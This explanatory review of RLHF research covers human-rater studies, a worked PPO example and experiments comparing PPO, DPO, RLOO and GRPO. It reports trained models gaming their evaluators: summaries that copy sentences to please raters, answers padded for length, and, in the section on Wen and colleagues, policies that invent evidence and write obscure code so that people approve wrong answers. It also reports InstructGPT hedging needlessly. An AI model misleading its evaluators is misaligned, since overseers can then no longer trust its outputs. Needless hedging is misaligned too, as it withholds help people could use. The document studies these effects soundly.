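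The comparison does not show which method makes better use of human judgements. Flow-GRPO's rewards came from programs and networks that could score any number of new images, whereas DPO's main advantage is that it can learn from a fixed set of human choices without such a scorer. The measures of success were also automatic, so they do not show which method's images people would prefer.

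## Language models judged by human raters

Text rarely has a true score to check against, so the main evidence on RLHF for language models comes from people who compare answers. OpenAI developed the method in three studies. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to write in a given style and to summarise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarisation with larger models and better-trained raters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a wide range of customer requests and produced InstructGPT. All three teams trained a reward model on human choices, then optimised the language model against it using PPO with a KL penalty.

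| Study | Policy size (parameters) | Human judgements | Agreement between raters | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | 5,000 per style task, 60,000 per summarisation task | 38% on style, 46% on summaries | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 | 72% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,000 prompts | 73% | 50% |

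The chance levels differ because raters in the 2019 study picked the best of four texts, while the other figures are for comparisons of two. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so InstructGPT's reward model learned from between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, not counting ties.

### Style, copying and a reversed sign

In the style tasks, the model read a short excerpt from a book and wrote another 24 tokens. Raters chose the most positive continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Ziegler and colleagues then tested the trained policies on 1,024 new excerpts, and three raters decided each comparison by majority vote. The policies beat the original model in 88% of comparisons on positivity and 86% on description. The positive policy also won 77% of comparisons with a policy trained with PPO to score well on a classifier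 of product reviews. Human choices evidently contained information about what makes a story happy that the classifier lacked. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

Summaries were harder. The table shows how often raters preferred the summaries of a policy trained on 60,000 choices.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
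| Model trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row undermines the others. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The one real advantage of copying is accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the policy's made only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 from the model that imitated human summaries. But raters also preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences to its human-written summary 97% of the time, and the researchers did not believe this preference reflected quality.

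The researchers' instructions had told raters to penalise invented information but had not mentioned copying. A rater in a hurry can quickly check whether a sentence appears in the source, so some probably used copying as a test of accuracy. New judgements also arrived continuously during training, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless rater's choices by the time the researchers identified that rater. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time but with the raters only 38%. PPO had optimised what the raters rewarded, so the fault lay in their judgements.

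In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that raters would like least. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. Raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

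### Summaries that raters preferred to human ones

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected judgements. They sent raters a large batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained a new policy and repeated the process. The pauses between batches left time to check the raters' work. New raters received paid training with feedback on their choices, and the researchers dismissed those who performed worst. Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73%.

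The task was to summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summary to the post author's own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still, and 45% of its summaries got the top mark on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

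Simple copying rules did poorly on Reddit posts with the new raters, so copying doesn't explain these results, but length explains part of them. The policies wrote summaries near the upper length limit, and longer summaries cover more of the post. To adjust for length, the researchers fitted a model that predicted raters' choices from which two writers were being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. With the lengths set equal, the larger policy's win rate against human summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size.

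The comparison with human writing also depends on who wrote the human summaries. Reddit users had written them for their own posts, about two-thirds of which were about relationships. On news articles, which the policy had never trained on, its summaries scored 5.25 out of 7. The news sites' own highlights scored 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, but both were much longer than the policy's summaries.

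### A PPO run from prompt to weight update

InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying earlier versions of the model, and included requests for brainstorming, stories, answers to questions and summaries. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

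The run that produced the largest model needed four networks:

| Network | Parameters | Starting weights | Training changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 billion | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reference model | 175 billion | Same as the policy | No |
| Reward model | 6 billion | A smaller GPT-3, then trained on human rankings | No |
| Critic | 6 billion | Same as the reward model | Yes |

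Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model small because training a 175-billion-parameter version was unstable, and because a critic of that size would have greatly increased the compute needed. They ran PPO as follows:

1. The policy writes one answer to each of 512 prompts, and the program stores the probability of every token it samples.
2. The reward model reads each prompt with its complete answer and returns a single score. The reference model computes its own probability for each token, which determines the KL penalty at β = 0.02.
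3. The critic predicts the remaining reward at every token, and the program turns these predictions into advantages.
4. The program splits the batch into eight minibatches of 64 answers and takes one gradient step on each, with PPO's clipping at ε = 0.2.

The full run used 256,000 answers, which makes 500 batches and 4,000 updates.

In this example, an answer has three tokens and the reward model scores it 1.5. The critic's predictions below are invented, and λ is 0.95, as in Stiennon and colleagues' runs.

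| Token | log(policy / reference) | Reward | Critic's prediction before the token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.014 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.492 | 1.4 | 0.09 |

The score comes with the last token, but the first token gets the largest advantage. The critic's estimate rose from 0.9 at the start to 1.4 by the third token, so most of the increase came early. The update makes all three tokens more likely, with the strongest push on the first. Clipping can affect this answer only if the answer falls in a later minibatch, after steps on other prompts have changed the policy.

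### Keeping other abilities

The first InstructGPT runs made the model worse at several standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining into PPO. For each minibatch, they also computed the gradient that makes a sample of GPT-3's pretraining text more likely, multiplied it by 27.8 and added it to PPO's gradient before updating the weights. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated, which doubled the training time.

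These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

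A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for the pretraining text. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the learned reward. The penalty holds the policy near the reference model only on the prompts used in training, whereas the pretraining text covers much more.

Raters liked the versions trained with and without pretraining text about equally. They saw only answers to customers' prompts, so an 18-point drop on reading questions did not affect their preferences.

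### Reproducing the summarisation results

PPO's results with simulated robots had depended heavily on implementation details. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues found the same with text in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), when they repeated the Reddit summarisation work using openly available Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They list 25 details, many of them missing from the original paper or easy to get wrong.

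The reward model learns to score a summary only at the token that marks its end, and its output at any earlier token is meaningless. In one example, the outputs began at −4.87 and were still negative shortly before the end, where the actual score was 0.65. A summary without an end marker has no valid score, so the training program gives it −1, which also teaches the policy to finish within the length limit. Many programs use the end marker to pad short texts to a common length and then ignore all padding during training. The real end marker is then ignored too, so the model never learns to stop.

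The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions for unfinished text are just as meaningless, and it has to learn to value unfinished summaries during the run. Huang and colleagues still recommend this start, citing earlier evidence that it improves the first updates. They also switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy would give the same token two different probabilities, and PPO's ratios would differ from 1 before any update.

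With these details in place, one learning rate worked for every stage and model size, and win rates rose with size as they had in the original study. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones almost 80% of the time. The study confirms that other researchers can make the training work, but it doesn't replicate the original result with human raters.

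The smallest models were less reliable. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs had a higher penalised reward than the others but won less than 20% of comparisons, because the policy had begun to omit the spaces between words. Reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 77% for the largest.

### What reinforcement learning added

A policy trained with RLHF benefits from demonstrations, a reward model trained on people's choices, and policy gradient updates that raise the reward. Comparing it with the original model measures their combined effect. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this figure is a poor guide to how much PPO contributed.

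InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. PPO started from a separate supervised run, which was shorter and included some pretraining text. This difference probably matters little, because changing the starting model had only small effects in the researchers' tests. They had also used the reward model to choose the best version of the supervised model, so the baseline had already benefited somewhat from human comparisons.

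The 73% still reflects both new information and a new algorithm. InstructGPT learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts that the supervised model never used. Raters might have improved the supervised model just as much by spending the same hours writing more demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that their study also lacks this comparison. Their raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and they could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality summaries for a model to imitate.

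Reranking separates the reward model from the policy gradient. Best-of-N sampling from the supervised model uses human comparisons without any reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, raters judged their summaries to be of similar quality. They mention this only briefly and give no figures. PPO also moved further from the supervised model to get there. The KL divergence of best-of-N has a simple formula,

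log N − (N − 1) / N

which gives 3.9 for N = 128. The final PPO policies had divergences of 14 and 18.

This evidence suggests that the improvement in quality came from the reward model, and that PPO's contribution was to reduce the computation needed for each summary. Best-of-128 generates and scores 128 summaries for each one it returns. The larger PPO policy took about 320 GPU-days to train, but then needed to generate each summary only once. PPO can also reach higher rewards than reranking a practical number of samples, but this helps only while the reward model remains accurate.

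InstructGPT's PPO run used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. On customers' prompts, RLHF improved the ratings more than making the model a hundred times larger did. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, supervised models and models trained on public collections of language tasks, but not with reranking, so their win rates don't show how much of this improvement reranking could have achieved.

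### Who the raters were and what they saw

About 40 contractors supplied InstructGPT's training data and most of its evaluations. The researchers chose them partly because their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups. Most comparisons went to only one contractor each, so the data don't show where contractors would have disagreed.

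To check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the raters who produced its training data, Ouyang and colleagues hired others who had produced none and had not taken the selection test. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group, and they agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%. The reward model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 72% to 70%, on raters whose choices it had not seen. But the new raters came from the same agencies as the first group, and neither group had written the prompts, so both had to guess what the customer wanted.

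The texts were also easy to judge. Style continuations had at most 24 tokens, and summaries had at most 75 in the 2019 study and fewer than 48 in the 2020 one. InstructGPT's answers could be longer, but raters had general instructions to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked. These studies therefore contain little evidence about answers that require an expert to check or take an hour to check.

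Length biases the reward model as well as human raters. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other raters preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. PPO then optimises the language model for this exaggerated preference for length.

How raters judge confidence depends on their instructions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, flatter the user or run long. InstructGPT, however, sometimes hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility.

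### Better answers or more convincing ones

Raters' preferences alone don't show whether an answer is better or only looks better, so Wen and colleagues used questions with known answers. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. People then judged whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after PPO. The 35 raters for the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

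| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before PPO | Error rate after | Rise in approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

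Rater approval rose in every case, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the second reward model, raters did worse than chance. On the reading task, the policy had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and that failed on cases the raters' own tests didn't cover.

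Nobody designed these rewards to encourage deception. The first reward model was trained on widely used data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The programming result is weaker evidence about learned rewards, because the reward there was an incomplete check rather than a reward model. Wen and colleagues chose this check to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It agreed with an individual rater's verdicts almost as well as another rater did.

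Time pressure probably made the problem worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too many to read carefully in three minutes, and the correct answers came from people who had no time limit. The small models may also have had little room to become more accurate, which would make persuading raters the easier way to raise the reward. RLHF doesn't necessarily have this effect when the model can improve at the task and the rater can check its answers. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers that should have relied only on the text in the prompt, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters also produced these figures, but they could see the text.

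## Head-to-head comparisons of PPO, DPO and simpler methods

OpenAI's studies with human raters did not test PPO against another method of training the same model on the same comparisons. After 2023 such a test became easy to run, because DPO needs only the comparisons. The first results favoured DPO, but later ones mostly favoured PPO. Experiments that changed one thing at a time suggest that the source of the training answers matters more than the algorithm that learns from them.

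### DPO's first tests

The researchers who introduced DPO compared it with PPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the true reward and the comparisons, so the researchers could measure the reward exactly. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. An inaccurate reward model can't explain PPO's shortfall in that case, so PPO must have optimised the objective poorly.

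The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 study. GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. The researchers also compared the two policies directly.

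| Judge | Preferred DPO's summary to PPO's |
|---|---|
| People | 58% |
| GPT-4, with instructions to consider conciseness | 54% |
| GPT-4, without those instructions | 47% |

GPT-4 tends to pick longer summaries than people do, so a small change in its instructions reversed the result. Most later comparisons also rely on AI judges or automatic benchmarks.

The third task, answering users' questions, hardly tested PPO. The researchers tried a public model that others had trained with PPO, but found no prompt or setting with which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO matched or beat best-of-128 sampling, which they then used as a rough substitute for PPO. This failure and the one on film reviews raise the possibility that PPO lost because it was badly set up.

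### Tuning PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that ChatGPT and Claude used PPO, while DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks. They started with ordinary PPO and a batch size of 64, then added three changes one at a time. They first rescaled the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread, then made the batch much larger. Finally, they let the reference model slowly follow the policy, because a fixed reference may keep the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks.

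| Version | Dialogue score | Introductory programs | Competition programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The dialogue policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored by a reward model that was not used in training. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote the programs, and the figures show how many problems it solved within five attempts. It received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

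On introductory programming tasks, PPO ruined the model without tuning and improved it with tuning. On dialogue, where the reward was learned, tuning made almost no difference, and even untuned PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611. When GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers directly, it preferred tuned PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with the rest tied.

Xu and colleagues also tested *iterative DPO*, which generates new answers between rounds of training and labels them with a reward model. This reduced PPO's lead to 36% against 28%. The effect was larger in a safety experiment, again with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model had first learned from general instructions, which were unlike the answers in the safety comparisons.

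| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

DPO improved when either the model or the comparison data was changed to make the model's own answers more like those in the data. Iterative DPO eventually matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful.

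The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of them after supervised training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO. The DPO model, which was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than its own programs, had begun to write meaningless code. DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, so the zero seems to reflect a failed training run more than what DPO can do. These programming experiments also used a verifiable reward, so they are weak evidence about optimising a learned one. With a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO did slightly worse than supervised training on all three levels of difficulty in the first set of programming problems.

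### Data matters more than the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on five sets of comparisons. DPO used the comparisons directly. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used prompts from the same set. The table shows average scores across 11 benchmarks. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training.

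| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Users of Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's human raters | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, labelled by AI | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, with separate AI ratings for several qualities | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. The difference is statistically significant, but switching from the worst of these datasets to the best raised DPO's score by 6.3 points. A developer would therefore do better using DPO with good comparisons than PPO with poor ones.

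The gap between PPO and DPO also varied by skill. PPO was 2.9 points ahead on coding and 1.3 on reasoning but 2.5 behind on truthfulness. Its models more often worked through problems step by step, which may explain the lead in reasoning. PPO's 2.3-point lead on safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, whose users often seem to prefer toxic answers. Training on their choices reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods produced about equally safe models.

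With PPO, a developer can also improve the reward model and the prompts. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. In best-of-16 sampling, this raised the gain over the starting model from 5.8 points to 10.3. With PPO, the average across all benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points, mostly because accuracy on school mathematics increased from 53% to 58%. The better reward model therefore helped best-of-16 sampling far more than it helped PPO, perhaps because the policy gradient depends on more than the reward model's accuracy.

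Choosing prompts for a specific task had a narrower benefit. PPO can train on prompts for which nobody has compared any answers, because the reward model can score any answer the policy generates. With the larger reward model and mathematics questions as prompts, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mixture did not improve the overall average.

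PPO kept its advantage over DPO when training started from a newer model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter reward model. PPO has to train two extra networks and generate text throughout training, so whether a lead of about a point justifies the extra computation depends on the application.

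### Why a pretrained model needs less of PPO

Much of PPO's overhead comes from what it adds to the plain policy gradient. *Back to Basics* compared PPO with simpler policy gradient methods on summarisation and dialogue, using Llama and Pythia models. A plain policy gradient had a higher win rate than PPO for every combination of model and dataset, by 3.2% to 20.3%. RLOO, which uses the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt as its baseline, beat both PPO and DPO in every combination. It also beat RAFT, which samples several answers and imitates only the one with the highest reward, whereas RLOO also learns from the low-scoring answers.

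The explanation in *Back to Basics* is that PPO guards against noisy gradients and ruinous updates, which are less of a danger when a pretrained model already favours a few sensible tokens. One can see the effect on noise by calculating the average squared length of ∇log π with respect to the logits of a single choice, which is

1 − sum of the squared probabilities

One minus the sum of the squared action probabilities is 0.94 for a uniformly random policy over the 18 actions of an Atari game. For a language model that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.095, about a tenth as large. A critic therefore has little noise to remove in the language model's case.

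Clipping also had little effect. On average, it affected less than 5% of the loss in each batch, and turning it off did not noticeably change how fast the reward rose. This finding applies when the policy changes slowly during training. When developers take more steps on each batch, or when the sampling and training programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens, runs without any limit on updates can collapse.

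It is clearer that RLOO outperforms PPO than by how much, because the measured gap depends on how well PPO was implemented and tuned. RLOO is itself a policy gradient method, so its success is evidence that PPO's critic and clipping are unnecessary, but it doesn't explain why policy gradient methods outperform DPO.

### The same loss with different answers

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its use of a reward model and the source of the answers it trains on. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed only the source of the answers and used the IPO loss throughout. The offline version learned from a fixed dataset. The online version learned from pairs of answers generated by the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same dataset labelled the better answer in each pair. A separate "golden"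 preference model was used in place of human judges in the final evaluation.

The tuning effort favoured offline training, because the researchers pooled offline results from many settings but used a single fixed group of settings online. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four public datasets and generally did better at any given KL divergence from the starting model. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpful dialogue than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

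Both versions used the same human choices, so Tang and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in the data, the loss and the size of the policy. Neither a wider range of answers nor the quality of the answers in the dataset explained it. The gap also remained with larger policies and with a loss that didn't contrast two answers.

They found, oddly, that offline policies were better than online ones at judging answers but worse at writing them. Judging here means picking the answer with the higher implicit reward under the policy. The most reliable way to improve offline training was to use comparisons between answers like those the starting policy would write.

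### Six explanations for the online advantage

Swamy and colleagues, who proved that RLHF and DPO have the same solution under idealised conditions, ran an even more tightly controlled experiment. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Both versions used the DPO loss and the same starting model, comparisons, settings and number of updates. The reward model started from the same supervised model, with one extra layer to output a score.

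For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries for each post, ranked them with the reward model and used the best and worst as a new pair. They sampled only once, before training, while PPO samples continually. They also tuned offline DPO heavily, and it scored much higher than in earlier work. Online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was still 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller fractions of the human comparisons.

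Online training even improved a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons offline. The researchers sampled new summaries from the finished offline policy and trained it on the reward model's rankings of them. This required no new human judgements and improved the policy more than a second pass through the original data did. It also improved the objective that both methods aim to optimise, so the gain was not just an artefact of using GPT-4o as the judge.

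They considered six explanations. Their evidence on the first five was as follows:

1. Answers from the current policy might simply be better to learn from. The researchers rejected this by argument alone, because such answers are redundant in theory.
2. Offline training might fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. Both versions used the same regularisation, however, and the gap remained. SimPO, an offline method that has no reference model at all, also performs well on several benchmarks.
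3. Redundant samples might still make a good policy easier to find. To test this, the researchers added summaries of other posts and nearly tripled the online training set. The win rate barely changed.
4. A reward model might make better use of varied data than a policy can. They therefore built a narrow dataset of pairs from the supervised model, with GPT-4o's choices as labels. Online training from the supervised model now only matched offline training. But when they started from the offline policy and sampled again, online training still improved it.
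5. A reward model might judge unfamiliar text better than a policy's implicit reward does. This was true when they used each to pick the best of N summaries. But the ordinary reward model was also more accurate on familiar text, so the real puzzle is why it learned more from the same comparisons.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Their sixth explanation is that many tasks have a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A reward model sees the finished text. A policy has to choose each token before the rest exists, so its choice must reflect all the ways the text could continue. With an entropy bonus and no reference model, the optimal logit for a token is, up to a constant,

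log(sum of e^reward over all possible completions after that token)

Suppose a text can begin with "The" or "A", and each has two possible completions. The completions of "The" have rewards of 4 and 0, and both completions of "A" have a reward of 2. The logits are log(e⁴ + e⁰) = 4.02 for "The" and log(e² + e²) = 2.69 for "A", so the policy should begin with "The" 79% of the time. A reward model only has to score the four finished texts, while the policy has to learn how those scores combine, and in a real summary each opening word has far more than two completions.

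Swamy and colleagues propose that training a network on comparisons finds a fairly simple reward function if one exists. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for this reward. Offline training searches through every policy, including many that aren't optimal for any simple reward, so it needs more data to find a good one. With unlimited data, the difference should disappear.

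Judging a summary seems to be easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of N summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, which the researchers could test.

They tried to create this situation in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which leave very little to plan. Additional online training raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the same order. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training did not help here, although there was still room to improve, since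 a second pass of offline training raised the score slightly.

### Other readings of the same results

Both of these tests changed more than the difficulty of judging. A reward model cannot score ROUGE-L accurately without access to a post's reference, and online training with a poor reward model would probably fail under any of the six explanations. Two-word summaries also limit how much better one policy can be than another, and GPT-4o supplied the comparisons for that task because no human ones existed.

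The result with the narrow dataset in the fourth test is also hard to explain under the hypothesis. Learning a reward model first should have helped there too, since summarising was no easier than before. But online training lost most of its initial advantage when the offline pairs came from the model about to be trained on them. The advantage returned when the researchers sampled from the improved policy. This fits the finding by Tang and colleagues that offline training works better on answers like the policy's own.

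The argument against the first explanation is also weaker than it looks. Fresh samples can't contain new information about human preferences, but they show which mistakes the policy makes now. If the policy has started to repeat itself, the reward model can give its new answers lower scores. A fixed dataset may contain no such answers, so a limited number of offline updates might never correct the repetition. The equivalence theorems concern the best possible policy, and a training run can stop well short of it.

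The tests of the six explanations all used short summaries, models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and an AI judge. The gap is better established than the reason for it, because Tang and colleagues also found the gap in dialogue. Swamy and colleagues predict that it will be larger in tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations with many turns.

### DPO on fresh answers against GRPO

Swamy and colleagues used no policy gradient, so their result leaves open whether one would have done better with the same fresh answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how often the program that generates answers received the latest weights. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training.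 In the online version, the generator was updated at every step, and in intermediate versions it was updated every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

One set of runs used mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, and the other used requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, with a public reward model scoring the answers. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval, uses an AI model to judge answers to such requests. GPT-4 judged the answers for the AlpacaEval figures below, and GPT-4o judged those for ArenaHard.

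| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Changing the source of the answers raised DPO's AlpacaEval win rate by 30 percentage points. Switching the loss from online DPO to GRPO lowered that win rate by 8 points but raised the ArenaHard score by 4. On mathematics, the two losses differed by less than the margin of error. Updating the generator only every 100 steps still gave 58.9% on mathematics, but it made training on chat requests too unstable.

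Offline DPO lagged behind even though its answers came from the starting model, so the answers also had to be refreshed as the policy changed. Part of the effect may come from variety. The chat runs went through their 1,000 prompts in about 32 steps, so a full run of 1,500 steps on fixed answers would repeat each pair nearly 50 times, whereas an online run gets new answers on every pass.

In this study, GRPO was close to a plain policy gradient with a group baseline. Lanchantin and colleagues took one update per batch, so they needed no probability ratios or clipping, and they omitted the usual division by answer length and standard deviation. DPO learned from two answers per prompt, while GRPO used the whole group. To test whether this mattered, they gave DPO every pair of a right and a wrong answer on the mathematics problems. They also trained with the DPO and GRPO losses added together.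 Neither change made a substantial difference.

Some online DPO runs suddenly diverged until the researchers adjusted the optimiser. On chat requests, the policies wrote longer and longer answers because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The AlpacaEval figures correct for length, and the researchers also accounted for length when they chose which version of each policy to test. They used only one starting model and one learned reward.

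These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that iterative DPO did worse than supervised training on programming, while PPO did much better. The two teams prepared their preference pairs differently. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs for each problem in the first programming benchmark, and if all five were wrong, they used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen answer. On hard problems, many of the chosen answers were therefore programs the model would not have written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong. This difference may explain much of the conflict, but nobody has tested that explanation by running both procedures on the same task.

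### Training without differentiating the policy

Evolution strategies go a step further and dispense with ∇log π. The training program makes many copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each one. Every copy answers some prompts and receives an average reward. The program then moves the original weights towards the noise that led to high rewards. If σ is the typical size of the noise, the estimated gradient is

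average over copies of reward × noise / σ²

Suppose a model has a single weight of 2.0, and the noise added to it has size 0.1. A copy with weight 2.1 earns a reward of 0.6, and a copy with weight 1.9 earns 0.4. Multiplying each reward by the change in weight and dividing by the square of the noise size gives 6 and −4. Their average is 1, which is positive, so the program increases the weight. This estimate uses the same log-derivative identity, but with the randomness in the weights instead of the tokens.

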